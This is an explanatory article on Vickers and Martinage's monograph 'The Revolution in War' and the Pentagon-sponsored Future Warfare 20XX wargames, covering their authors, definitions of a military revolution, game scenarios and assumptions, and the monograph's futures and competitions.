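# "The Revolution in War" by Michael Vickers and Robert Martinage, and the Future Warfare 20XX wargames

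## The authors, their institute and the idea of a military revolution

*The Revolution in War* (2004) is a monograph on the future of warfare by Michael Vickers and Robert Martinage, then analysts at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence research institute in Washington. They argue that a revolution in the conduct of war had been under way since the mid-1970s, when the United States began looking for technology to offset the larger forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The revolution consisted of precision weapons, stealth, unmanned systems, the military use of space and networked forces, and in 2004 the United States still had a monopoly on it. Vickers and Martinage thought the monopoly could end within two decades and that a competitor might leapfrog the United States in some fields. Many of their ideas go back to Future Warfare 20XX, a series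 of Pentagon-sponsored wargames set in about 2025–2030, which the two men had reported on in 2001.

A precision-guided weapon is a bomb, shell or missile that steers itself to its target or is steered there by an operator. A force's signature is whatever sensors can detect from it, such as radar reflections, heat, noise or radio signals. Stealth means keeping that signature low enough to avoid detection or targeting, and it depends on tactics and route planning as well as on an aircraft's shape. A battle network connects sensors, communications, commanders and weapons, so that one part can strike targets that another part detects. A crew in Nevada needs such a network to fire a missile from a Reaper drone at a Taliban leader in Pakistan, but a pilot can bomb a telephone exchange at a known address without one. Anti-access and area denial means keeping an enemy's forces out of a region, or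 making it too dangerous for them to operate there. It counters power projection, which means sending military forces far from home and sustaining them there.

### The Pentagon office and the institute

The Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-range military comparison, sponsored the 20XX games and had earlier started the American debate to which the monograph belongs. The office dates from 1973 and, according to CNAS (2025), another Washington defence institute, came out of a deal that Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, made with James Schlesinger, who ran the Pentagon. Its job was to give the defense secretary an independent view of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including where it was heading and where each side had the advantage. Andrew Marshall directed the office from its early years and made it focus on the long term.

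The office's current status is unclear. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure and asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild it in line with his priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025). The Department of Defense's (2026) official list of Pentagon posts from June 2026 includes Net Assessment among its former and disestablished positions, but the Wikipedia article *Office of Net Assessment* says the office is operating again on a smaller budget.

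CSBA's funding came from government contracts and from grants by foundations, companies and individuals. Its director in the early 2000s was Andrew Krepinevich, who had written the office's 1992 study of the subject as Marshall's military assistant. Krepinevich, Vickers, Martinage and the sponsor therefore belonged to one small circle. Barry Watts, who served two tours in the Office of Net Assessment, joined CSBA in 2002 and wrote much of the later history of the idea, also belongs to it. Agreement among these people that a revolution was under way should count for less than agreement among strangers.

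### Vickers and Martinage

Vickers worked in operations before he turned to strategic theory. From 1973 to 1986 he served as an Army Special Forces soldier and officer and then as a CIA operations officer, and in the mid-1980s he was the principal strategist of the CIA's covert programme against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, according to the Department of Defense's biography *Michael G. Vickers* (2013). In November 1993 he wrote "A Concept for Theater War in 2020" for the Office of Net Assessment. As Vickers and Martinage (2001) recount in *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series*, the paper became a table-top wargame in 1994 and a full seminar-style game in late 1995. CSBA joined the project as a subcontractor in late 1996. Vickers was its senior vice president for strategic studies from 1996 to 2007.

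On 23 July 2007 Vickers became Assistant Secretary of Defense for Special Operations/Low-Intensity Conflict and Interdependent Capabilities. He took the formal oath on 18 October, according to the caption of a Pentagon photograph, DVIDS's *Michael G. Vickers takes the oath of office* (2007). He was the defense secretary's senior civilian adviser on counterterrorism and irregular warfare. "Interdependent Capabilities" meant that he also oversaw the core capabilities of strategic and conventional forces, and the Strategic, Special Operations, Joint Forces and Transportation commands. These included many of the forces whose future he had been writing about. In March 2011 he became Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, with authority over the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office among others, and he stayed until 2015. He was later a visiting lecturer at Texas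 A&M University's Bush School of Government & Public Service.

Martinage, the wargamer of the pair, had by 2014 spent more than 14 years designing, running and analysing over 40 games, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' biography *Robert Martinage* (2014). He followed Vickers into the Pentagon in 2009 as Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary in the same office, where he worked on special operations and counter-terrorism. He also led a two-year, department-wide effort to plan investment in a future "family of systems" for long-range strike, which is the work in the two official biographies closest to the monograph's subject. He was Deputy Under Secretary of the Navy from 2010 to 2013, and from June 2013 he performed the duties of Under Secretary, leading work on the Navy department's 2014 and 2015 budgets. He resigned in January 2014 at the request of Navy Secretary Ray Mabus,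 whose office cited a loss of confidence, according to *Navy's Acting Undersecretary Forced to Resign* (2014). He then returned to CSBA.

The official biographies of Vickers and Martinage show that both men had the chance to act on their ideas. Such biographies list responsibilities but rarely show who persuaded whom, so they don't establish whether any weapon exists because of the monograph.

### From Soviet theory to an American assessment

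The idea of a military revolution came from Soviet theorists. CSBA's *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010) explains that they counted two in the twentieth century. Motor vehicles, aircraft and chemical weapons set off the first during the First World War, and atomic weapons and ballistic missiles set off the second. From the mid-1970s the theorists discussed a third. It centred on the "reconnaissance-strike complex", their name for a combination of precision-guided weapons, wide-area sensors, and automated command that could bring the two together almost in real time.

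The Soviet Union had invested heavily in tanks, armoured vehicles and tactical aircraft since the late 1960s, and by the late 1970s its commanders were fairly comfortable about the balance in Central Europe. American research threatened to make that investment worthless. The Assault Breaker programme, begun in 1978, used an airborne radar to find armoured columns far behind the front and missiles carrying guided submunitions to hit them within minutes. By December 1982, tests had shown that this was feasible. Watts (2013) reports in *The Evolution of Precision Strike* that Soviet authors expected such systems to cause destruction ten times deeper than on the Eastern Front in the Second World War, with a probability of 0.6 to 0.9 that a single shot would kill its target. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in 1984 that the new weapons would raise the destructive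 potential of conventional arms by at least an order of magnitude and bring them closer to weapons of mass destruction.

In his foreword to Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*, the published version of the 1992 study, Marshall noted that the Americans were building the new systems while the Soviets theorised about them. His office had noticed the Soviet writings in the 1970s and first concluded that, since these systems frightened Moscow, further investment in them would frighten Moscow more. He asked only later whether the theorists were right. In December 1990, as American forces gathered in the Persian Gulf, he asked Krepinevich to think about how military competition might change. They met again on 24 January 1991, in the first days of the air campaign against Iraq, and discussed how to recognise a new form of "blitzkrieg".

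Watts judged that most parts of a reconnaissance-strike complex were present in the Gulf War, but that nobody had yet joined them into a system that could hit a fleeting target. The F-117 stealth aircraft flew 2 per cent of the sorties and struck 40 per cent of the strategic targets. But about 92 per cent of the more than 230,000 munitions used in the air campaign were unguided, and American forces had almost no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even after a launch revealed their position.

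Krepinevich's study circulated in July 1992 and concluded that a period of major change had probably begun. The term "military-technical revolution" led some readers to think only of technology, so the office soon replaced it with "revolution in military affairs", also a Soviet term. Krepinevich later settled on "military revolution".

### Three definitions and the German test

Three definitions from the following decade show how much the term could cover. Krepinevich published his in *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 article in The National Interest. Hundley gave his in *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (1999), which he wrote for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. Vickers and Martinage gave theirs on the second page of the 2004 monograph.

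| Source | What makes a military revolution | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Krepinevich, 1994 | New technology in many military systems, together with new operational concepts and new organisation, fundamentally alters how wars are fought. Effectiveness rises dramatically, often tenfold or more. | New weapons in old units with old methods |
| Hundley, 1999 | A change in the basic model of some part of warfare makes a core competency of a dominant player obsolete or irrelevant, or creates a new one in a new dimension of warfare, or both. | Any advance that does neither |
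| Vickers and Martinage, 2004 | A period of "discontinuous change" makes existing means of waging war "obsolete or subordinate". | Improvements that leave existing means in charge |

Hundley defines a core competency as a basic ability on which a force's other capabilities depend. The English archer's core competency was shooting an arrow through chain mail at 250 to 300 yards.

The German armoured campaigns of 1939–40 are the standard test case. German commanders concentrated their tanks in panzer divisions, coordinated them by radio, supported them with dive bombers, and sent them through the enemy's line deep into the rear. Poland fell in September 1939 and France in six weeks the following year. Better equipment does not explain the result. Krepinevich rates the British and French armoured forces of 1940 as roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality. Hundley goes further, arguing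 that the French had more and better tanks but spread them through the whole army as mobile fire support for infantry.

For Krepinevich this is close to an ideal case, because the technology was much the same on both sides and only the concept and the organisation differed. He excludes the Gulf War for the same reason, having found no dramatic change of doctrine and no major new kind of unit. American aircraft had already dropped about nine thousand laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in 1972, about as many as in the Gulf War. He compares the Gulf War to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where nearly five hundred British tanks broke the German line within hours but the British had no plan for what to do next. The tenfold gain is a much less decisive test than its prominence suggests. Krepinevich puts no number on the German gain, and he excludes the Gulf War even though a Pentagon advisory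 panel later estimated that precision-guided munitions were twelve to twenty times as effective as unguided ones per target killed, which would meet the tenfold standard.

Hundley's test depends on who loses. France in 1940 clearly meets it, because the French army was a dominant player in land warfare after 1918 and the panzer divisions made its core competency, the static defence of prepared positions, irrelevant. Poland is a harder case. Hundley cites it as a place where the new method brought an enormous advantage, but the Polish army was not a dominant player, so on a strict reading its defeat alone could not have shown that a revolution had occurred. CSBA's 2010 paper compared the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq to Poland in 1939, as victories for new weapons over opponents who had nothing comparable.

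Vickers and Martinage's definition is less demanding than Hundley's. It requires the old means of fighting to become "subordinate" to others, but it does not require a new organisation or a setback for a dominant player. Subordinate means can remain in use, as infantry and artillery did in 1940, when they stopped deciding campaigns by holding a line. CSBA calls the definition very close to Hundley's, and it is similar in spirit, but it omits the condition about a dominant player, which was the easiest part for an outsider to check. Applying it therefore depends on judging when one means of fighting has become secondary to another.

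The looser wording suits the claim Vickers and Martinage made in 2004, that a revolution in war was already nearly three decades old. Krepinevich held in 1994 that a revolution had begun but was still in its early stages, perhaps at the equivalent of the early 1920s. Hundley thought in 1999 that it was too soon to say whether the current changes would amount to a revolution, though elsewhere in the same chapter he lists stealth and precision weapons in 1991 among his examples. He would be convinced if aircraft with guided anti-armour munitions could reliably stop a division or more of enemy tanks without help from the Army's own armoured forces. With the looser wording, Vickers and Martinage did not have to point to an event of that kind.

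All these authors define a military revolution by the size of the change rather than its speed, so a revolution can take three decades. A speed criterion would be hard to defend, because the pace of the historical cases varied widely. The German army began experimenting with tanks in the early 1920s, almost two decades before its campaign of 1940. The US Navy first tried out aircraft in 1910 and took nearly three decades to develop carrier warfare. The machine gun was essentially complete by the 1870s but did not transform European warfare until 1914, while the atomic bomb went from project to use in four years. Rivalry between states is one of the things that sets the pace, so a criterion that included the bomb but excluded the tank and the carrier would mainly measure how hard states were competing at the time.

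Krepinevich does allow for a sudden shift. He writes that changes accumulate slowly until soldiers recognise that their old measures of strength no longer work, just as water cools gradually but turns to ice at one temperature. The French reached that point in May 1940. Many German generals had also doubted the new method until the breakthrough at Sedan.

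## The Future Warfare 20XX wargames and what players did in them

The designers of Future Warfare 20XX assumed that a military revolution was already complete, while Hundley was still asking whether one had begun. Their games officially had no fixed year, which avoided arguments about when particular weapons would arrive. Work and Brimley (2014) later borrowed the idea of an unspecified year for *20YY*, their study of robotic warfare.

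### Nine games and three invasions

Between November 1995 and December 2000, the Office of Net Assessment sponsored nine major games and six workshops. The defence contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) ran them, later with CSBA. These were seminar games, in which teams discuss a situation and decide on a move. One or more American teams played against one or more opposing teams, making three or four moves over three or four days. Each team had eight to twelve players, most of them majors and colonels who already worked on future warfare. Australia, Canada, Germany and Sweden also sent representatives.

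The opponent was the "large peer competitor", an expansionist autocracy modelled on a rising China. By 20XX it had absorbed Taiwan and controlled an Asian common market, but it was short of energy and water. The designers wrote three basic scenarios around those shortages:

- The competitor invades an independent Siberian Republic, the present Russian Far East, for its oil and gas, claiming to protect its own nationals in Vladivostok and Khabarovsk.
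- It enters Kazakhstan to pursue Uighur militants, secure a pipeline and obtain water.
- It intervenes in an Indonesian civil war to install a friendly government and reach the country's gas fields.

Vickers and Martinage explain that the designers chose these wars more for the military problems they posed than for their political plausibility. Kazakhstan forced the American teams to fight deep inland. Siberia and Indonesia together produced a naval campaign stretching from the Bering Sea to the South Pacific. The competitor usually had short supply lines and the chance to strike first. Japan and a unified Korea stayed neutral, which made it harder for American forces to reach the fighting.

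Most other games about the military revolution gave players modernised versions of existing forces plus a few new weapons, and asked them to invent revolutionary methods. Players usually put the new weapons into traditional units and kept their old methods. The 20XX designers therefore gave players a complete warfare regime, meaning the weapons, methods and organisations that dominate war in a given period. Players received a description of the regime, detailed force lists, a doctrine and some candidate concepts, which they could develop or drop as long as they followed the regime's basic rules. The force lists included alternative ways of doing the same job, so the designers could see which ones players preferred.

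The designers used some of the players' ideas in later games. In the second game, players proposed a "UAV tender", a large stealthy aircraft that would launch, recover, refuel and rearm about a dozen small combat drones. The designers added it to the American forces.

*Wargames* (Haffa and Patton, 2001) gives an example of the problem this method avoids. Haffa and Patton had both played on each side in the annual Army, Navy and Air Force games. At the Navy's 1998 game, a group of technology specialists had to project what naval firepower might be available in 2010. Their instructions were to leave out the arsenal ship, which would have carried many missiles and a very small crew, because the Pentagon had just dropped the real project. So a budget decision from the 1990s limited what players could consider for 2010. A ready-made future prevents this, but it also means the designers decide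 many things in advance that players might have discovered for themselves.

### The fixed assumptions

Throughout the series, the designers assumed that nuclear weapons would keep wars between great powers limited. Each side would largely spare the other's homeland, hold back the most destructive information and biological attacks, and avoid trying to overthrow the other's government. The restraint on attacking homelands favoured the competitor in an Asian war, because its missiles and aircraft could operate from protected territory next to the battlefield.

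They also assumed that offence would beat defence. Vickers and Martinage stated the rule as "if you can be seen, you can be killed". Each side would have enough stealthy, accurate missiles to exhaust the other's interceptors. Lasers could destroy some missiles within seconds, but reflective coatings or a spinning missile body would make them less effective. Missile defences were useful but did not change the course of a campaign.

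Finally, the designers assumed that stealth would still work, and they counted decoys, jamming, dispersal, miniature machines and hiding under water as stealth too. Sensors would improve enormously, and some radars would find vehicles under trees, but methods of hiding would keep pace. Vickers and Martinage point out that if sensors had completely overtaken hiding, forces could hardly have moved and war would have shrunk to long-range missile duels. The assumption therefore also let the players plan a war of movement.

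Within these limits, the designers assumed eight advances. Long-range precision strike could hit moving targets, and a country could deny enemies the use of the sea for 1,000 kilometres or more from its own coast. Space and computer networks had become separate areas of combat, and biological warfare had advanced. Many aircraft were stealthy or unmanned, much naval power had moved under water, and robots accompanied widely scattered ground troops. The competitor had concentrated on strike, sea denial, space, information and biological warfare. The United States had pursued everything except land-based sea denial and offensive biological weapons.

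Vickers and Martinage thought that the regime would survive if one or two of these advances, such as those in space or biological warfare, did not happen. But they thought a change in any one of the three basic assumptions would produce a substantially different kind of war. They considered all three assumptions probable, accepted that they might be wrong, and kept them constant so that they could compare the games.

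### Fighting in Siberia

In the Siberian scenario, the competitor attacked from positions next to the border and supported its troops from its own territory. It could find and sink most non-stealthy ships within a few thousand kilometres of its coast, and its missiles could strike any nearby airbase. American aircraft flew from Alaska. The American teams had to stop the invasion quickly and then fight for cities such as Khabarovsk and Vladivostok.

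The heaviest American ground unit available was the Combined Arms Regiment, whose main combat vehicles were stealthy and electrically driven and weighed ten tons each. Only one in four had a crew. Ten tons was light by the standards of 2001, when the Army was planning a 20-ton vehicle for its future force, but teams still often chose not to deploy the regiment. It added little, because drones overhead and submarines offshore could supply the same firepower. It was also large enough for enemy sensors to detect, and its vehicles were hard to deliver, supply and withdraw. Teams also made little use of stealthy attack helicopters, which needed too much fuel.

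They relied instead on soldiers in powered exoskeletons, robotic suits that let a soldier carry heavy weapons over long distances without tiring. The games' version also had armour, sensors, controls for support robots, and a projector that created false images of the wearer. The designers had intended the suits for specialised infantry fighting in cities. In the first game, players took the suited soldiers out of their larger units and sent them across open country to hunt the weapons that were keeping other American forces away. Later teams used the same tactic.

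In the Siberian version, stealthy transports flew over the North Pole and dropped the soldiers, who travelled overland in small, scattered groups. Steerable parachutes delivered supplies along their route. The soldiers then attacked mobile guns, anti-ship missile launchers and ballistic missile launchers at the same time, so that more forces could follow. The crews of those weapons could hit targets hundreds of kilometres away but were poorly equipped to fight off infantry at close range.

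Every such attack exposed the attackers for a period that Vickers and Martinage call a "time flank". It opens when a unit does something that trips the enemy's sensors, such as firing, moving or resupplying, and closes when the enemy can no longer track and target the unit. Distant missiles could destroy a unit that was winning a close fight if the fight went on too long. Seizing ground was also much easier than holding it, because troops who stay in one place become a fixed target.

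Because so few soldiers could get in, the teams also changed how they organised them. A joint task force combines units from different services under one commander. In 2001 the American military fully integrated its services only at its highest operational levels, such as an Army corps. The game designers had moved this integration down to the regiment or the individual large ship. The players took it much further down, creating hundreds or thousands of "micro joint task forces", each formed for one mission and then disbanded. One might combine a satellite passing overhead, a drone or submarine ready to fire, and a single soldier in an exoskeleton who identified the target or finished the fight. The exoskeleton regiment would then mainly train and equip its soldiers, much as a submarine squadron does for its boats.

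In the eighth and ninth games, players had to break into the Sea of Okhotsk and the Sea of Japan, which the competitor had closed with mines, sensors, submarines and shore-based missiles. Players planned to send unmanned submarines first to map a route through the mines. They preferred to mark the mines and steer around them, because destroying them might give away the operation. The unmanned submarines would then cut or move the competitor's sensors and lay a friendly array just inside the entrance. Crewed submarines could then enter the area the array covered, and the process would repeat further in. The players recognised that this plan probably needed underwater communications to improve by an order of magnitude.

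In the cities, Vickers and Martinage thought that new sensors could turn a defender's refuge into a "glass prison". Tiny drones and radars that see through walls would locate the occupying troops, long-range weapons would cut off their supplies, and the attackers could destroy them group by group. The players developed three ways of doing this:

| Method | Forces needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
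| Siege with sensors and long-range weapons | Very few ground troops | Could drag on and cause mass food shortages among civilians |
| Small specialist units working with local troops and partisans | A limited number of highly equipped soldiers | Takes time to train and organise the local fighters |
| Assault with larger ground forces | Light infantry, armoured vehicles and helicopters | Impossible until the enemy's anti-access weapons are weaker |

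Teams preferred to work with local fighters, who would do most of the house-to-house fighting and receive American intelligence and air support in return. Vickers and Martinage acknowledged that the "glass prison" has a serious limit, because defenders with their own networks of small sensors could also see the attackers coming. In a city of perhaps tens of millions, a small force would depend heavily on winning over the population.

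### Deterrence, bait and unfinished wars

The games also led Vickers and Martinage to question how the United States deters an attack. A visible fleet near an enemy's coast may deter very little if the enemy expects to sink it within hours, or doubts that Washington would risk it. They proposed an "invisible presence" of missile submarines, submerged missile containers and stealthy drones. The United States would regularly demonstrate their firepower so that the enemy knew they existed, but would keep their locations hidden. It might still need visible forces to reassure allies.

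Their model was the Cold War ballistic missile submarine, which deterred attack while staying hidden. The comparison is weaker than it looks because one surviving nuclear-armed submarine could destroy many cities, while a conventionally armed one carries a limited number of ordinary warheads. Deterrence also depends on what the enemy's leaders believe, and the games are poor evidence of that because American and allied officers played the part of an Asian autocracy.

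With both sides hiding, teams looked for ways to make the enemy reveal itself. Vickers and Martinage call this "information baiting". A cheap drone might imitate the signature of a valuable aircraft, and if a missile battery switched on its radar or fired, a stealthy armed drone nearby would attack it. An unmanned underwater craft could imitate the sound of a dropped wrench to attract an enemy submarine. "Missile sponge" tactics used many decoys to make the enemy waste missiles and expose its launchers. Teams also mixed real and imaginary units to draw attention away from a landing.

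Many of the weapons in the games favoured whoever struck first. An aggressor could hit a neighbour's airfields, command posts and power grid, attack the satellites of the neighbour's allies, and seize important places before help arrived. Vickers and Martinage nevertheless concluded that denial, which means preventing an enemy from achieving its aims even if its forces remain undefeated, might be a sturdier strategy than preemption.

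If the competitor captured Siberia's oil fields, the United States might be unable to drive it out, but could stop it from exporting the oil by occasionally striking a wellhead or pumping station. The competitor could hit power stations and government buildings whenever the local authorities tried to restore services. Both sides could do this with very little force, and neither could easily make the other stop. Vickers and Martinage warned that such a war could be very hard to end and that frustration might lead one side to escalate. They also suggested a "porcupine strategy" of arming threatened countries beforehand with mines, missiles and drones to slow an invasion and increase the invader's losses.

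In several early games, players valued satellites armed with lasers, which seemed able to destroy ballistic missiles soon after launch and to attack other satellites. Players lost interest in later games because an enemy could protect its missiles in several ways and because each large, expensive satellite was an attractive target. This change came partly from players learning the rules, since the designers had assumed that countermeasures would limit the effect of lasers. The teams playing the competitor repeatedly attacked American satellites to leave the US military "deaf, dumb, and blind".

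### What the games can and cannot establish

Many of these findings follow from the assumptions. Submarines did well in games whose designers assumed they would remain hard to find. An invisible presence makes sense if anything visible gets destroyed and stealth still works. The stalemate between two denial strategies depends on each side's long-range weapons being safe at home, and the nuclear assumption kept them safe. Vickers and Martinage themselves recommended that future games relax the limits on attacking the homelands of nuclear powers. Playing nine games with the same assumptions doesn't make those assumptions more likely to be true, but it does show where they lead, which is useful, especially when the result is as unexpected as the advantage of denial.

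The players' choices are more informative where they surprised the designers. Vickers and Martinage call the popularity of exoskeletons a "key surprise" and the very small task forces an organisational one. American forces had no stealthy surface ships in the first six games. Players in the sixth asked for them because a submarine can sink a merchant ship but cannot stop and search it, which enforcing an embargo requires. This example is less dramatic but may be the most convincing, because the players' argument doesn't depend on any forecast about 2025.

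When the series began, nobody had a programme to develop an exoskeleton, and participants doubted that anyone ever would. Players chose the suit because of the abilities that the designers had given it, so their choice shows that soldiers would find such a suit extremely useful if it existed. Engineers would have to determine whether anyone could build one. Games can sometimes help by identifying a technical obstacle. Haffa and Patton report that the Army's games revealed that there was no practical way to store enough energy for its proposed vehicles, which prompted research into fuel cells.

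Vickers and Martinage warned readers to interpret the findings in light of the assumptions and scenarios, and not to draw overly strong conclusions from them. They still used the players' preferences to support detailed advice on what the Pentagon should buy. Vickers had also written the original concept and then helped judge the results, so outside evidence is particularly valuable.

Wargames run by the Army, Navy and Air Force produced two of the same findings as 20XX. Haffa and Patton found that the service games all pointed to the value of stealthy forces that could clear the way for others, and that opposing teams were tempted to attack American satellites. They regard it as a good sign when separate games with different scenarios reach the same conclusion. The agreement is only partly independent, though, because service planners drew on studies that predicted much the same missile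 threat.

They also describe how a game's result can depend on a doubtful number, a problem they call "Garbage in, Gospel out." One Air Force game tested whether a small force at primitive bases could halt an armoured invasion. RAND research had already suggested that the force's anti-armour weapons might achieve only a fraction of their advertised success against a clever enemy in difficult terrain. The assessors used the advertised figures anyway, and the plan appeared to work.

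*The Strategic Meeting Engagement* (Blackwell 2000), a study from the same sponsor and contractor, gave ground vehicles a much larger role than the 20XX teams did. It drew on other games about the military revolution to plan a war against Iran in 2025. American ground forces would fly directly from the United States into battle and defeat armoured corps in hundreds of small engagements. One measure of success was the number of combat vehicles that aircraft could deliver. Iran was a weaker opponent than the large peer competitor, which may explain part of the difference, but the choice of games may explain more. Blackwell's material included the Army's Dominating Maneuver series. The *Dominating Maneuver Workshop VI Summary Report* gives the purpose of that series as exploring the role of manoeuvre in the new conditions, which made the games likely to find a use for ground manoeuvre.

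Designers can at least make such influences visible. Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) stress in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* the need to explain a game's assumptions, and the reasons for them, to players and to anyone who later draws lessons from it. Vickers and Martinage did this well by describing their assumptions at length before presenting any findings.

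Blackwell proposed testing some of the ideas in real trials. Aircraft would fight their way from Nevada to simulated landing sites in Texas and New Mexico, and platoons with stand-in vehicles would practise moving in scattered groups over distances of about 80 miles. According to Haffa and Patton, Andrew Marshall, who had sponsored the games, also thought it was time to move on to experiments. Congress cut the experimentation budget requested for Joint Forces Command, which was responsible for such trials across the services, from $500 million to $30 million.

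## The argument of "The Revolution in War"

CSBA's summary of the monograph, published under Martinage's name, presents the argument as four premises, three possible futures and six military competitions that would determine which future occurs.

Vickers and Martinage are more confident in some premises than in others. They state as fact that a revolution has been under way since the mid-1970s and that the American military has so far had a monopoly on it. They call major advances in ten underlying capabilities "likely" over the next one or two decades. They are more careful about rivals, saying that the revolution "could" start to threaten the United States within two decades and that any competition would probably be highly asymmetric, with rivals investing in different weapons instead of copying American ones. They call it "entirely conceivable" that a competitor could leapfrog the United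 States in some areas.

### A revolution since the mid-1970s

The first premise is based on five features: precision attack in any weather, stealth, unmanned systems, the use of satellites by forces in the field, and early forms of networked and joint-service warfare.

The mid-1970s starting date needs some defending, because guided weapons are much older. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, begins with the radar network that directed British fighters in 1940 and the first guided weapons to succeed in combat, in 1943. That September, German bombers sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with two radio-guided bombs. Laser-guided bombs also predate the mid-1970s. The United States flew some 870 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 and lost eleven planes without bringing down a span. On 13 May 1972, fourteen F-4s knocked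 a span off its abutment with 24 laser-guided bombs, though they also dropped 48 unguided ones.

The deliberate strategy of offsetting the Warsaw Pact's numbers with such weapons did begin in the mid-1970s. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, mainly drafted a February 1975 Pentagon study that proposed conventional weapons with "near zero miss" as an alternative to nuclear strikes. Watts concedes that a revolution six decades in the making could just as well be called evolution, and he leaves the choice to the reader.

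The number of weapons used in two wars against Iraq is a rough test. CSBA gives the totals and percentages for the air campaigns, and multiplying them gives the other figures.

| | Gulf War, 1991 | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Air munitions used | More than 230,000 | Fewer than 28,000 |
| Guided share | About 8% | About 65% |
| Guided weapons | About 18,400 | About 18,200 |
| Unguided weapons | About 211,600 | About 9,800 |

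The number of guided weapons hardly changed, and the small difference could be due to rounding. The guided share rose eightfold because American aircraft dropped about 95 per cent fewer unguided weapons. Outside the air campaign, the use of guided weapons fell. Watts reports that American forces fired about 6,000 Hellfire and TOW anti-tank missiles in 1991 and some 560 in 2003, none of which are in these totals.

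These figures are still good evidence that air attack had changed. In 1991 the usual way to destroy a target was to drop many bombs near it, and by 2003 American air forces could overthrow a government with little bombing of this kind. The guided weapons had changed too. A laser-guided bomb needs clear air because cloud or smoke can hide the laser spot it follows. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), first used in 1999, works in any weather. It is an ordinary bomb with a tail kit that uses satellite signals to steer it to a set of coordinates. It cost less than $33,000, compared with almost $2 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile. Nearly 44 per cent of the guided weapons used in the 2003 air campaign, or about 8,000, had satellite guidance. The flat total therefore does not show the change that Vickers and Martinage put first on their list.

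Under Vickers and Martinage's definition, whether the change amounts to a revolution depends on what has to become "obsolete or subordinate". Unguided bombing had clearly become subordinate, but the air forces, carriers and armoured units that fought in 2003 had not. CSBA judged in 2010 that guided weapons had mostly made these traditional organisations more efficient at what they already did. Stealth had also spread slowly. CSBA calculated that stealthy fighters and bombers would make up less than 8 per cent of the Air Force's combat aircraft once it had received its last F-22, more than 25 years after the first stealth aircraft entered service.

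American tank crews had not adopted guided weapons for fighting other tanks, and Watts thinks they were right. A shell from a tank gun crosses two or three kilometres before the target can get out of the way. Submarine crews, whose targets can turn, dive and stay underwater for weeks, had needed homing torpedoes since the 1940s.

The enemy in both wars was also much weaker than the United States. Watts takes the 2003 campaign as strong support for the idea that an old way of fighting stands little chance against a new one. But the campaign may equally show that a very good army will usually beat a poor one, and it's impossible to tell from the munitions figures which explanation is right.

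### The monopoly and the ten capabilities

The monopoly in the second premise covered the whole combination of weapons, sensors and networks, used at global distances. Other countries had guided weapons, and the Soviet navy had built a complete system for attacking aircraft carriers by the 1980s. Watts explains the American lead largely by cost. Satellite navigation of GPS quality is so expensive to maintain worldwide that only the United States had managed it since the end of the Cold War. A reconnaissance-strike complex had proved far harder to copy than the panzer division had been. In the early 1990s Marshall had imagined two such complexes duelling at long range, but by 2007 this had not happened because only one side had them.

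Watts thinks American dominance pushed weaker opponents towards nuclear weapons or towards insurgency and terrorism. This fits the third premise, that competition would be asymmetric, though the competitors in the summary are mainly states with missiles, satellites and computer-attack units.

The ten capabilities in the fourth premise are awareness, connectivity, range, endurance, precision, miniaturisation, speed, stealth, automation and simulation. Many weapons can share these capabilities, so progress in one can change several kinds of war at once. Better endurance, for instance, helps a drone wait over a road and an unmanned submarine wait outside a harbour.

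Progress in a capability such as automation does not guarantee that a military will use it. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small flying munition that could search an area with a laser sensor, recognise a target such as a mobile missile launcher and attack it without further instructions. CSBA reports that the technology appeared to work by 2005. Air Force leaders had insisted on a data link so that a person could intervene, and the service later abandoned the weapon. Watts points out that pilots had long accepted a narrower kind of autonomy in the Sidewinder air-to-air missile, which they cannot control after launch. Air Force leaders objected to a weapon that chose its own target from a wide area.

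### Three futures

Vickers and Martinage describe three directions the revolution could take after 2004. In the first, current trends and the existing warfare regime continue. American forces become more precise and better connected, and nobody seriously challenges them.

The second is a "revolution within the revolution". Strategic competitors make asymmetric use of disruptive capabilities, such as strong anti-access and area-denial networks and attacks on computer systems and satellites. The basic technology is still that of the existing revolution, but they now use it against the country that had the monopoly. A missile that can hit a building from 1,000 kilometres away helps an American commander attack a distant state, but if that state has the same kind of missile, it can threaten the airfield from which the Americans planned to operate.

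The third is a "successor revolution", which would break much more sharply with the present one. Vickers and Martinage give the example of a regime dominated by unmanned warfare. A military with many drones would not meet this description if crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles were still decisive.

Vickers and Martinage regard both the second and the third future as "highly uncertain". The three futures together cover almost everything that could happen, from no break to a complete one, so later events can hardly refute the set as a whole, but they can refute the more specific claims about who would compete, with what, and by when.

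### Six competitions

The character of the future regime would depend, they believe, on six competitions. The summary names them without defining victory. In practical terms, success would look roughly like this:

| Competition | Success for the first side | Success for the second side |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-access and area denial against power projection | Outside forces must stay too far away to affect the war, or lose too much by coming closer | Outside forces arrive, fight and receive supplies, perhaps by new methods |
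| Preemption against denial | A first strike settles the matter before the victim can respond | Enough defences survive to keep the attacker from its goal |
| Hiders against finders | Forces can move, fire and resupply without becoming targets | Sensors locate forces and track them long enough for weapons to hit |
| Space access against space control | A country can keep using satellites, or replace them, during a war | A country can decide who uses space and who does not |
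| Attack against defence, in missiles, information warfare and biological warfare | Enough missiles, computer attacks or pathogens get through to do the intended damage | The defender stops or absorbs enough of them at a bearable cost |
| Political-military coercion against counter-coercion | A threat or limited attack makes a government give way | The government can hold out or make the pressure too costly |

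In the 20XX games, Vickers and Martinage assumed who would win two of these contests, missile attack against defence and hiders against finders. "The Revolution in War" treats both as open questions, which makes its argument more cautious than the games.

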